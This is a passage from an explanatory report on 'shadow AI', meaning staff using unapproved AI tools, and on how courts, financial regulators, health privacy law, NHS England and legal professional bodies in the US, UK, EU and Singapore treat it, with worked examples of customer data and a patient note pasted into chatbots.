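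But Butler Snow was also lucky that both motions were about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Under Rule 11 of the US federal civil rules, a firm shares responsibility for a false filing by one of its lawyers unless the circumstances are exceptional, but the rule does not cover discovery motions. The judge had to use her general power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something equivalent, and she looked for it in the firm's own conduct. If Reeves had put the same citations in a motion to dismiss the case, the firm would have had to show that its circumstances were exceptional. Its policy might have been enough, but other firms can't count on that.

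The judge also had little evidence on whether the policy worked. Lunsford said no one had ever asked him for permission to use ChatGPT. His lawyers may not have wanted to use it, or they may have used it without asking, as Reeves did.

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prominent firms, made a similar admission in April 2026, when it wrote to a New York bankruptcy judge to apologise for AI-invented material in an emergency motion for the Prince Global Holdings case. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that opposing lawyers had found the errors and that, by the firm's own account, the motion's preparation did not follow its AI policies. The firm's standard review also missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. The review failure matters for the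 firm's own responsibility because a working review should catch a nonexistent case even when a lawyer ignores the AI policies.

Judge Manasco gave the user, the signatory and the supervisor the same main penalties, whereas Britain's Upper Tribunal considered a careless supervisor likely to be worse than a lawyer who fails to check their own work. The tribunal has also changed its claim form for judicial review. The lawyer who signs it must now confirm that every cited authority exists, that a reader can find it from the reference given, and that it supports the argument. A lawyer whose confirmation is false should ordinarily expect a referral. This makes it harder for a signatory to rely on Cranford's explanation that he trusted a superior's research.

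### Why false citations are a poor count of shadow AI

The Upper Tribunal reported a considerable increase in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025. This increase is not a measure of shadow AI, because approved tools also produce false material. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* cites *Cork v Smith* as proof that relying too heavily on AI built or adapted for legal work is also dangerous. When Butler Snow gave its lawyers an approved research tool, Westlaw's CoCounsel, it told them to verify everything the tool produced. Sullivan & Cromwell's admission does not establish that anyone used an unapproved product, since a lawyer can break an AI policy by failing to check the output of an approved one. In Mohammed's case, the likely source was an ordinary Google search, which few firms would think to prohibit.

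An opposing lawyer can catch a false citation by looking up the case, but most shadow AI use will never produce one. Judges learned that Mohammed had uploaded client emails only because an unrelated error brought him before them and they asked how he used ChatGPT.

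## What financial regulators require

US financial regulators usually focus on the firm and how well it supervised its staff, whereas judges have mostly disciplined individual lawyers for AI mistakes. No US financial regulator appears to have written a rule specifically about unapproved AI. Older rules on customer data, record-keeping and disclosure apply instead, and which ones apply depends on the type of firm.

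Suppose an employee pastes the names, Social Security numbers and account balances of 600 customers into a personal chatbot account and asks for a summary table. A bank, a brokerage and a mortgage broker would answer to different agencies and have to notify different people. The brokerage would also have to determine whether the chat is a business record, and a publicly listed company might have to tell its investors.

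### Protecting customer data

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial firms to protect customers' non-public information. Congress divided its enforcement by type of firm. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) enforces it for banks, depending on the bank's charter. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers brokerages and larger investment advisers through Regulation S-P. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers most of the remaining firms, such as mortgage brokers and payday lenders, through its Safeguards Rule.

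The FTC's rule applies to non-bank institutions, not to banks. Saurack's *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) describes this correctly, but National Law Review's *When Your Productivity Tools Become a Regulatory Problem* (2026) wrongly says the rule applies "not just to banks".

The banking agencies and the FTC set similar standards, though the FTC's rule is more detailed. The banking agencies expect a written security programme that guards customer information against unauthorised access, trains staff, and binds outside service providers by contract. An article in National Law Review argues that pasting customer information into an unmonitored tool probably breaches three provisions of the FTC's rule, because the AI provider is not an authorised user of the data, the firm has no log of what happened, and no contract obliges the provider to protect the information. This is persuasive,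 but the article goes too far in claiming that a firm's inability to see such use "creates presumptive liability", since one employee can get around a reasonable programme. The article later gives a better test, which is whether the firm reasonably designed its programme to prevent this kind of exposure.

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokerages under the SEC's supervision, fined Cash App Investing $375,000 in October 2025. According to FINRA (2025), the firm had not set up a supervisory system reasonably designed to safeguard customer information. Nothing suggests that AI was involved, but FINRA could bring the same charge against a brokerage that took no steps to stop employees from putting customer files into personal chatbots.

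The banking agencies also issued joint guidance in June 2023 on managing outside companies. Its steps are planning the relationship, investigating the company, negotiating a contract, monitoring performance and eventually ending the arrangement. These steps are hard to apply to a personal chatbot account because the employee, not the bank, made the agreement. They apply much more easily when a vendor adds an AI feature to software the bank already uses, since the bank is supposed to be monitoring that vendor. Wilson Sonsini expects bank examiners to check whether a bank had adequate policies and technical controls to detect and prevent unauthorised AI use.

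FINRA similarly recommends vendor contracts that, for example, prohibit putting sensitive data into "open-source" generative AI tools, according to Goodwin's *FINRA’s Annual Guidance Spotlights AI* (2026). Such a clause restricts the vendor but not the brokerage's own staff. The wording also repeats the Upper Tribunal's confusion in *Munir* about what "open source" means.

### Notifying customers, regulators and investors

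The table shows the main federal duties if the 600 customers' data reaches a chatbot provider.

| | Bank | Brokerage | Mortgage broker or other non-bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standard | Banking agencies' joint guidelines | Regulation S-P | FTC Safeguards Rule |
| Enforcer | OCC, Federal Reserve or FDIC | SEC | FTC |
| Notice to customers | As soon as possible, if misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible | Within 30 days, unless substantial harm or inconvenience is unlikely | Left to state law |
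| Notice to the federal regulator | As soon as possible | None under Regulation S-P | Within 30 days, if the data covers at least 500 consumers |

Banks also have to notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has seriously disrupted their operations or is likely to. Pasting data into a chatbot will rarely cause such a disruption. Saurack reports that larger firms had to comply with the new brokerage deadline by December 2025 and smaller ones by June 2026. The amended rule also extends a firm's safeguarding duties to service providers that handle customer data.

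Most of these duties depend on "unauthorised" access. The employee who pasted the data was allowed to see it, but the AI provider was not, which is probably enough to trigger them. The FTC's definition is the hardest to dispute, because it covers any acquisition of unencrypted information without the permission of the person it concerns. It also presumes that anyone who had unauthorised access to the information acquired it, unless the firm has reliable evidence that they did not. A mortgage broker whose employee pasted 600 customer records would therefore be wise to notify the FTC, even if the provider promised to delete them.

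State laws add their own deadlines, which are 30 to 90 days in most states that set one, according to Wilson Sonsini. Firms licensed by New York's financial regulator generally have 72 hours to tell it about a cybersecurity incident that they must also report to another government body.

Listed companies must also disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the SEC form for announcing important events. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must disclose the incident within four business days of concluding that it is material. To prevent companies from putting off that conclusion, the SEC requires them to reach it "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

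Community Bank's parent company filed two business days after judging that the leak was material and four business days after the bank discovered it. The filing would have been on time even if the filing period had started at discovery.

The filing does not settle whether Item 1.05 always covers such leaks. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" the information systems that a company owns or uses. If an employee uploads a file from a private laptop, as reportedly happened at Community Bank, a lawyer could argue that the upload took place outside those systems. Another could reply that the file must have left the bank's systems at some point. No court appears to have considered the question.

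### Whether a prompt is a business record

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokerages to keep the communications they send and receive that relate to their "business as such", including internal memos, generally for at least three years. The rule does not apply to commercial banks. Carlton Fields' *SEC Penalties for Off-Channel Communications* notes that investment advisers must keep only four categories of communications, including advice and orders to buy or sell.

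A brokerage must keep the supervisory procedures it adopts, but the SEC and FINRA have never decided whether it must also keep the AI chats used to draft them. In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan give the hypothetical example of a compliance officer who uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft a procedure. The firm adopts the draft, which turns out to lack key elements. When FINRA asks who wrote it, nobody has kept the prompts or the answers.

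Text used outside the chat is easier to classify than text that stays in it. FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI tool wrote them. Plyler (2025) explains in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* that chatbot output can count as correspondence or as a retail or institutional communication, depending on who receives it, and that the firm must review and keep it accordingly.

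| Text | Does a brokerage have to keep it? |
|---|---|
| An AI-drafted email sent to a client about an investment | Yes, as sent |
| An AI-written analysis of a trade, forwarded to a colleague | Yes, as an internal communication |
| A chat about a client's portfolio that stays in the employee's account | Unsettled |
| A question about a spreadsheet formula | Probably not |

Many commentators have concluded that FINRA requires firms to keep prompts. Archive Intel traces this conclusion to a single sentence in FINRA's 2026 oversight report. The sentence, in FINRA's *GenAI*, lists storing logs of prompts and outputs "for accountability and troubleshooting" among several practices that firms "may want to consider". This suggestion is about monitoring approved tools and creates no duty to keep records. Archive Intel's narrower reading is more credible because the company sells archiving services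 and would gain more from the stricter one.

FINRA published its next annual report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 25% of member firms had told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA's report recommends detailed activity logs for AI agents, but Almazora mentions no decision on ordinary prompts. The 25% figure covers only use that firms reported, so it does not measure how many firms have staff who use chatbots without the firm's knowledge.

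The best argument against keeping prompts is that a communication normally passes between people. Typing a prompt resembles searching a database or entering a spreadsheet command, and firms have not had to archive either. Diamond and Sheridan also consider the argument that a chat about compliance is not about the firm's "business as such". This argument looks weaker since a federal court in Illinois rejected a similar one about text messages in *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management* in February 2026.

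On the other side, they point out that a provider's staff may read what users type, so a prompt could be an indirect message to those people. They cite *Heppner* and reason that privilege could be lost only if there were human viewers. But Judge Rakoff found only that Anthropic was entitled to collect and disclose the chats, not that anyone there had read them. The remark in *Warner* that AI programs are tools, not persons, somewhat supports the opposite view.

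A stronger argument for retention is that AI chats show how a firm reached a decision. If employees work out a client recommendation in private chats and keep only the final email, examiners lose evidence that internal messages used to provide. This is a good reason for the SEC to extend the rule, but it does not prove that the current wording covers prompts.

Many firms are acting before the question is settled. Saurack advises treating any AI interaction tied to customer information as a record by default, and doing business only on approved platforms that keep logs. The drawback is that the firm builds up a large archive that an opponent can demand in a lawsuit.

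A brokerage can also be at fault even if it keeps every required record. FINRA Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business. A firm that knows its advisers discuss clients with personal chatbots and does nothing has a supervision problem, whether or not the prompts count as required records.

### The off-channel fines as a precedent

Large fines under the record-keeping rules began in December 2021, when JPMorgan paid $200 million over employees' use of WhatsApp and iMessage. According to Finance Magnates, 16 Wall Street firms paid a combined $1.1 billion in 2022, including $125 million each from banks such as Goldman Sachs and Barclays. The SEC (2024) reported more than $600 million in penalties against over 70 firms in its 2024 fiscal year. In January 2025 it fined another 12 firms $63 million, according to Global Relay's *New year, same SEC as 12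 firms hit with $63 million*.

Published totals differ, largely because two agencies were involved. The SEC counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion since fiscal year 2022, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties* gives a combined total of nearly $3.6 billion for the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator.

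FinTech Global's *How regulators are using old rules to catch AI firms out* (2026) lists employees feeding client data into public AI tools among the problems drawing examiners' attention, and calls the parallel with off-channel enforcement "intentional and direct". The parallel is close on supervision, since firms in the off-channel cases often had rules against personal messaging but did not enforce them. Vigilant's *FINRA Fines BD $750k (Recordkeeping & Supervisory Failures)* (2026) describes a brokerage whose representatives texted about business from 2019 to 2023, against its policies. An AI policy would probably not protect a firm that failed to enforce it either.

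The parallel is much weaker on record-keeping. A trader's text to a client is plainly a communication, so investigators only had to show that it concerned the firm's business and that the firm had not kept it. With a chatbot, they would first have to show that the chat was a communication. The chat would also be harder to find. A text leaves a copy on the recipient's phone, but the only other copy of a chat is with the AI provider, and the employee can usually delete it.

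The SEC's attitude to off-channel cases has also changed. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented from one in September 2024, writing that "it does not appear that firms have an achievable path to compliance". Milbank's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* reports that Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chairman, has also criticised the enforcement campaign. In its April 2026 results, the SEC stated that the cases had identified no direct harm to investors. Even so, it has refused firms' requests to soften earlier settlements, according to Holland & Knight (2025).

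FINRA still brings such cases, but its fines are much smaller than the SEC's. SEC penalties for off-channel messaging averaged about $24 million per action ($2.3 billion ÷ 95), roughly 30 times the $750,000 that FINRA imposed on the texting brokerage in January 2026. In April, FINRA (2026) reported another case, in which a firm had not reviewed or kept hundreds of business messages its representatives sent on unapproved channels.

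Diamond and Sheridan think the current SEC is unlikely to seek large penalties from firms that do not keep prompts, but warn that a later administration might. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a new administration taking office in January 2029 could still penalize a firm for not keeping a chat from 2026.

### What the April 2026 model-risk guidance changed

On 17 April 2026 the three banking agencies replaced their main guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty or misused model. Bankers knew the old guidance, from 2011, by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, and the OCC's older material on credit scoring and model risk.

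The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the guidance sets no enforceable standards, that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it, and that it is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Community Bank is far smaller. The agencies also said they plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

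Much everyday shadow AI use would fall outside the guidance even without the exclusion, because the guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A chatbot that tidies up a client letter produces no such estimate. The exclusion could matter if an analyst asked a personal chatbot to estimate loan losses. In either case, the bank must still protect the customer data.

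### Britain, the European Union and Singapore

Britain places more responsibility on named individuals. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each bank must assign responsibilities to senior managers approved by regulators. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine the manager personally, but they must show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined a former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 for how he had overseen an outside supplier before a failed IT migration.

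No British regulator appears to have used the senior managers regime over employees' use of chatbots. But the TSB case suggests that a regulator might ask whether a bank's technology chief knew staff were sending customer data to an outside company, and what he or she did about it. Most other bank staff also have to follow conduct rules that require due skill, care and diligence, so an employee who pastes customer data into a chatbot could be personally at fault as well. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, has preferred to rely on existing rules rather than write new ones for AI. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee urged it to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers whose firms use AI.

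The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for financial firms since January 2025, concentrates on technology suppliers. Firms must keep a register of their technology service contracts and include certain terms in those contracts, and the board is ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. Like the US guidance on outside companies, the register does not cover tools that employees use under private contracts, because it lists only the firm's own contracts.

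The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires a firm to report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The act defines an incident as something that compromises the security of network and information systems and also harms data or services. An employee who deliberately pastes data into an AI tool from a working laptop may expose that data without compromising any system. EU data protection law fits such cases better because it requires a firm to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Britain has kept the same deadline.

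Singapore has the harshest penalty of the three for the disclosure itself. Its Banking Act prohibits banks and their officers from disclosing customer information except in listed circumstances, and individuals who break this rule can face up to three years in prison. The exceptions include outsourcing that meets certain conditions, which an employee's private chatbot account is very unlikely to satisfy.

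The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, has also gone further than US banking agencies in writing AI guidance. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI, including generative AI, for all financial institutions. Firms would identify where they use AI, keep an inventory and assess the risk of each use. Such guidelines are not law, but the regulator can consider compliance when it judges how well a firm manages risk. An inventory would give a bank a reason to look for tools it never approved.

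### Whether the existing rules are enough

As of early December 2026, no financial regulator in these places appears to have publicly fined a firm for its employees' use of unapproved AI. The closest thing to a specific US instruction is an October 2024 letter from New York's financial regulator. The letter created no new requirements, but it suggested that firms that let staff use tools such as ChatGPT consider blocking queries that might expose non-public information to a public AI product.

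Some commentators see no need for special rules for AI. Risk Management Magazine's *How Regulatory Enforcement Is Shaping AI Compliance on Wall Street* (2026) argues that existing obligations on supervision, communications and record-keeping apply to AI as they do to any other tool, so a firm cannot excuse a failure by saying the technology is new. A panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology vendors took a similar view in July, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026).

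Others find the position too vague. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a column in American Banker, criticizes the agencies for removing SR 11-7 without replacing it, while acknowledging that it suited language models badly. According to the column, examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and monitors generative AI, so banks will have to guess what answer is good enough. The column also argues that a bank that bans unsanctioned tools still needs evidence that staff follow the ban, including on browser extensions and personal accounts, and a defined consequence when they do not.

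Both sides have a point because they are mostly discussing different issues. The existing rules are clear enough about a customer file pasted into an AI tool. The firm must protect the data and, in many cases, must tell someone if it fails to do so. The rules are unclear about which AI chats a brokerage has to keep, and saying that they are technology-neutral does not help a compliance officer decide. The SEC could answer that question in a page of guidance, much as FINRA used a short FAQ to confirm that firms are responsible for communications written by AI.

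## What health regulators and legal professional bodies require

US health privacy law is fairly clear about patient data. A hospital generally breaks it if staff send identifiable patient information to a chatbot provider without the right contract, even to help the patient. Legal professional bodies leave more to the individual lawyer, who has to judge whether a particular tool is safe enough for a client's confidential information.

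### Why HIPAA turns on a contract

HIPAA requires a hospital to have a business associate agreement with any outside company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits patient information on its behalf. Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* concludes that disclosing patient information to an AI vendor without this agreement is generally impermissible, whatever the purpose. A doctor can send a patient's notes to another doctor treating the same patient without a contract.

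A hospital would normally need a patient's written authorisation before a doctor shared the patient's information with a personal chatbot. This would be so even if the chatbot's provider worked for the doctor and not the hospital, and was therefore nobody's business associate, because the provider would then be an ordinary outsider. The doctor would also be breaking the provider's terms. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) bars customers without an agreement from using its services with patient information.

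The closest precedent is a July 2016 settlement over cloud storage. Crowell & Moring's *The Office of Civil Rights Issues Demanding HIPAA Guidance* describes it as involving an organisation that had stored more than 3,000 people's records with a cloud company without an agreement. The organisation was Oregon Health & Science University, where trainee doctors had been keeping patient lists in Google's online services. The university paid $2.7 million, a sum that also covered stolen devices. Doctors who use personal chatbots for work are doing much the same thing as the trainees, and in that case the regulator pursued the employer.

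That regulator, the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) in the US health department, also addressed cloud companies that do not know they hold patient data. According to Crowell & Moring, OCR advised these companies to correct the problem within 30 days of when they knew or should have known about it, and accepted that they may have a defence. The guidance included no similar relief for the hospital.

### One discharge note and the four factors

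Suppose a hospital doctor pastes a discharge note into a personal ChatGPT account and asks for a version the patient can understand. The note includes the patient's name, date of birth, record number, dates of stay and new HIV diagnosis. It also records that she conducts the orchestra in a small town and collapsed during a rehearsal.

The disclosure is impermissible, but the hospital must notify the patient only if it also counts as a "breach". Under US federal regulations, the hospital must presume a breach unless it weighs at least four factors and shows a low probability that the information was compromised (eCFR, *§ 164.402 Definitions*).

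The first step is to check three exceptions, none of which applies. Two cover good-faith or inadvertent mistakes in which the information stays with people authorised to see it. The third covers a recipient who could not reasonably have kept the information, but ChatGPT saves chats by default. Encryption does not help either, because the provider decrypts the text to process it.

The hospital has to consider which identifiers the note contains and how easily someone could work out who the patient is. Here, her identity is obvious. The diagnosis also makes the disclosure more serious than if the note were about a sprained ankle, because an employer or neighbour who learned of it could treat her differently.

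*The recipient.* When the health department adopted this test in 2013, it said the risk is lower if the recipient is legally bound to protect health information, as another hospital would be. A chatbot company has security staff and a published privacy policy, so it is much safer than a stranger. But when an employee uses a personal account, the company has no HIPAA obligations to the hospital, and its terms allow some staff and contractors to read chats for certain purposes.

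*Whether anyone acquired or viewed the information.* The hospital cannot rule this out, because the provider has received and stored the text. After recovering a stolen laptop, by contrast, a hospital can sometimes prove that nobody opened the files. The doctor can show the hospital the chat, but neither can see whether anyone at the provider has read it. This factor therefore counts against the hospital, though less heavily than if a named person were known to have read the note.

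*How far the hospital has reduced the risk.* The doctor can delete the chat, though permanent deletion can take 30 days. Written assurance from the provider that it had destroyed the text and not trained on it would be better, but a hospital with no contract may struggle to get this. If the doctor left training switched on, the note may enter a training set before the chat is deleted.

On these facts, the hospital would be unlikely to show a low probability of compromise, so it should notify the patient. It must do so without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. It reports breaches this small to the health department once a year. If the provider had also received 500 other patients' notes, the hospital would have to notify the department within the same 60 days.

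Deleting the patient's name before pasting would not have been enough. HIPAA doesn't apply to information that the hospital has properly de-identified, but the usual method requires removing 18 kinds of identifier. These include record numbers, all dates more precise than a year, places smaller than a state (with a limited exception for partial postcodes), and any other unique characteristic. A town has only one orchestra conductor, so anyone who lives there could identify the patient from the mention of the rehearsal. A hospital can instead have a statistical expert certify that the risk of identification is very small, but no doctor would arrange that for a single letter.

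The outcome could differ if the doctor had removed every identifier except a discharge date, switched training off and deleted the chat the same afternoon. The note would still count as patient information, but the hospital could reasonably decide that compromise was unlikely, record its reasons and notify nobody. Under the law, the hospital makes the first assessment and bears the burden of proof. OCR appears to have published no decision applying the four factors to a chatbot, so hospitals do not know how strictly it would apply them.

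### What the US privacy enforcer did in 2026

In an April speech, OCR's director, Paula Stannard, said that HIPAA's Security Rule applies to AI as it does to any other technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026). OCR named exposure of patient information without a business associate agreement among the main risks. It already pursues organisations that fail to analyse their security risks, and it plans to penalise those that identify risks but have no detailed plan for managing them.

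That campaign could reach shadow AI indirectly. Physicians Practice (2026) argues that a medical practice's annual risk analysis should now cover generative AI, including ChatGPT. If so, a hospital that has never considered whether its staff use chatbots could be at fault even if no one has pasted a patient record into one. The penalty may be small, though. The same article describes a $10,000 settlement over a missing risk analysis, an amount OCR set low because of the provider's finances.

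The health department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) appears to have announced no settlements over employees' use of AI tools. The year's known settlements concerned a ransomware attack on a company health plan, announced in June (HHS, 2026), and a patient's access to records, settled in August. Fisher (2026) notes in *Record Access Remains an Issue* that the pace of settlements had slowed significantly over the previous year and a half. With so few cases of any kind, the lack of settlements over AI tools is weak evidence of how often such disclosures occur.

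In November the department also finished revising HIPAA's Privacy Rule, almost six years after proposing the changes, according to Alder's *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (2026). The revision is mainly about care coordination and patients' rights over their own records. Hughes reports in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (2026) that patients will get their records faster. Staff could easily misunderstand the part about apps. A patient may choose to send her own record to an app that has no contract with the hospital, but her doctor can't make that choice for her.

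### NHS England and unapproved notetakers

In England the main warnings have been about ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. On 9 June 2025 NHS England told organisations to stop using scribes that did not meet its standards. According to *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), from Essex LMC, a committee that represents local GPs, suppliers were approaching practices directly, and many had not shown that they met those standards. Practices had to complete clinical safety and data protection assessments before using a scribe.

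A GP practice can therefore approve a tool and still break the rules. SSLMCs, another group of local medical committees, pointed out that every deployment needs a trained clinical safety officer and that it was unrealistic to expect each practice to appoint one. The regional bodies meant to help often could not yet do so. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS's digital blind spot*, saw the warning as a sign of a wider problem, that many clinicians did not know digital tools carried any legal duties.

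Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* (2025) quotes NHS England's statement that liability would fall on "the local NHS trust, primary care practice or individual clinicians". A trust runs a group of hospitals or other services. The statement doesn't make clear when a doctor would be liable rather than their employer, but NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests that liability is more likely to fall on the employer. It explains that a trust cannot delegate its duty of care to patients, so claims may fall to the trust if nobody else is clearly liable. It adds that there is little case law. NHS England may have mentioned individual clinicians partly as a deterrent.

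The same document states that it is not meant for people who want to use unauthorised apps outside their organisation's supervision. NHS England gives clinicians separate advice in *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in May 2026. Clinicians should check that their organisation has approved the product and, if it has no policy, ask its IT, clinical safety or information governance team. They do not need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care, but they must tell the patient at the start of the session and respect a refusal. A doctor secretly using a private app would find it hard to inform patients honestly, because the suggested wording refers them to the organisation's privacy notice.

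The 2025 warning required any scribe that summarises consultations to be registered as at least a Class 1 medical device, the lowest risk category. That changed in July 2026, when NHS England and the MHRA, the UK medicines and devices regulator, issued a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). It announced that some tools intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Tools meant to support diagnosis or treatment still count as medical devices. The Royal College of Physicians objected that near-identical products could face different rules depending on how their makers describe them, and worried about responsibility falling on individual clinicians and trusts.

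The change does not make an unapproved scribe acceptable. Organisations still have to deploy these tools safely, and clinicians still have to check every note.

### Patient safety is a separate question

A signed contract makes it lawful to send patient data to an AI company, but it doesn't make the company's answers correct. A doctor who asks an unapproved chatbot for a drug's maximum dose, without mentioning any patient, discloses nothing protected by HIPAA, but a patient could die if the doctor follows a wrong answer.

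Alex Tyrrell, technology chief for health at Wolters Kluwer, said in Healthcare Brew's *'Shadow AI' continues to lurk in healthcare settings* that false information was less of a problem than privacy, because staff know AI makes mistakes and check its output. Peter Bonis, the company's chief medical officer, was less confident in those checks. He told Healthcare Dive that even when a human is supposed to check, errors "may not be adequately intercepted at the point of care".

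Recent English cases support Bonis. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes errors that patients often noticed themselves, collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because a scribe had dropped the word "null" from a test result. Another scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

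These anecdotes can't show how often scribes make errors. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) explains that the watchdog began its research because patients had complained of errors, so it was bound to find some. Nor do the examples show that unapproved scribes are worse, since the tools involved are in use across the health service and nobody has reported how many had local approval. Approval should add someone whose job is to look for errors. NHS England expects organisations to keep a log of hazards and audit the notes, and no one does that for an app on a doctor's own phone.

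In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and clinician group, issued guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. They ask hospitals to sign business associate agreements where patient data is involved, use the minimum data necessary, watch for re-identification, monitor how tools perform after deployment and train staff in each tool's limits. They also advise checking tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork.

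The guidance and the certification that followed it are both voluntary, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*. The guidance also depends on the hospital knowing which tools it has. A hospital can't ask a vendor how it tested a product for bias if a nurse is using that product without telling anyone. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it remains unclear in the US who should set the rules, validate the models and pay when things go wrong, even for tools that hospitals chose themselves.

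The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals record AI errors as they do other patient safety events and share them confidentially with an outside body. This could help with unsanctioned AI use, but the confidentiality mainly protects the identities of the hospital and the patient. A nurse who reports a dangerous answer from an unapproved chatbot still has to tell a colleague which chatbot it was.

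### What the American Bar Association asks of lawyers

Most states base their professional conduct rules on the American Bar Association's (ABA) model, though the ABA itself cannot discipline lawyers. In July 2024 its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies the model rules to generative AI. The opinion is advisory and leaves most decisions to the lawyer handling the case. It does not ban generative AI or endorse any product.

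On competence, the committee asks lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what the specific tool can and cannot do, but not to become experts. How much of the output they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not have to reread every contract it later summarises. This approach works poorly with shadow AI, because an associate who hides a tool from the firm is unlikely to have tested it that way or to have a colleague who has.

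The confidentiality section is stricter. Before entering client information, a lawyer must assess who might gain access to it, inside or outside the firm. If the tool is "self-learning", meaning it learns from what users enter and might reveal it later, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent. The lawyer must explain why they want to use the tool, what information will go in, how others might use that information against the client, and how the client benefits. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

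A personal ChatGPT account with training left on fits that description fairly well. Switching training off makes the answer less certain, because the opinion addresses learning and disclosure, not product settings. The lawyer would still have to consider access by the provider's staff, how long the provider keeps the data, and the possibility of a court order. The committee expects lawyers to read the terms of use or consult someone who has. It also warns that a self-learning tool used only inside a firm could reveal one client's secrets to colleagues who are not allowed to know them, a risk that enterprise accounts do not remove.

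Lawyers must answer truthfully if a client asks about their use of AI, and they should raise it themselves if the output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to settle, but they don't have to disclose every use. In court, the duty of candour requires them to check citations and arguments before filing and to correct any false statements they have made. Managers must set clear policies on permitted use, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff follow them, so a single memo banning chatbots, with no follow-up, is probably not enough.

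State and city bars have since issued more specific guidance. North Carolina's 2024 opinion treats an AI company much like any other outside vendor. Lawyers may use it for client work after finding its security adequate, but should generally keep client-specific information out of publicly available tools. Under Oregon's 2025 opinion, which distinguishes open tools from closed ones, lawyers should get informed consent before entering client information into an open tool. In December 2025, the New York City Bar, a voluntary association, advised lawyers to get a client's consent before using an AI notetaker to record their conversation. Doctors in England, by contrast, only have to tell the patient and let them refuse.

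These opinions guide disciplinary authorities but do not bind them. In 2026, California's state bar consulted on going further by addressing AI in the conduct rules themselves.

### Solicitors in England and Wales

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) can discipline solicitors and their firms. It has mostly relied on its existing codes, which require solicitors to keep clients' affairs confidential and hold them accountable for work they supervise. In a 2023 report on AI, it warned that staff could expose confidential information by putting case details into an online tool such as ChatGPT. As of early December 2026, the SRA does not appear to have adopted a conduct rule specific to AI.

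The Law Society, which represents solicitors but cannot discipline them, gives more direct advice. In its guide to generative AI, it tells them not to put confidential data into a free online tool if their only relationship with the vendor is as a user. This is simpler than the ABA's approach and easier to remember, but a trainee who pays for a personal subscription might think the advice no longer applies, even though the firm still has no contract with the vendor. The ABA committee's question about who can gain access would cover that case.

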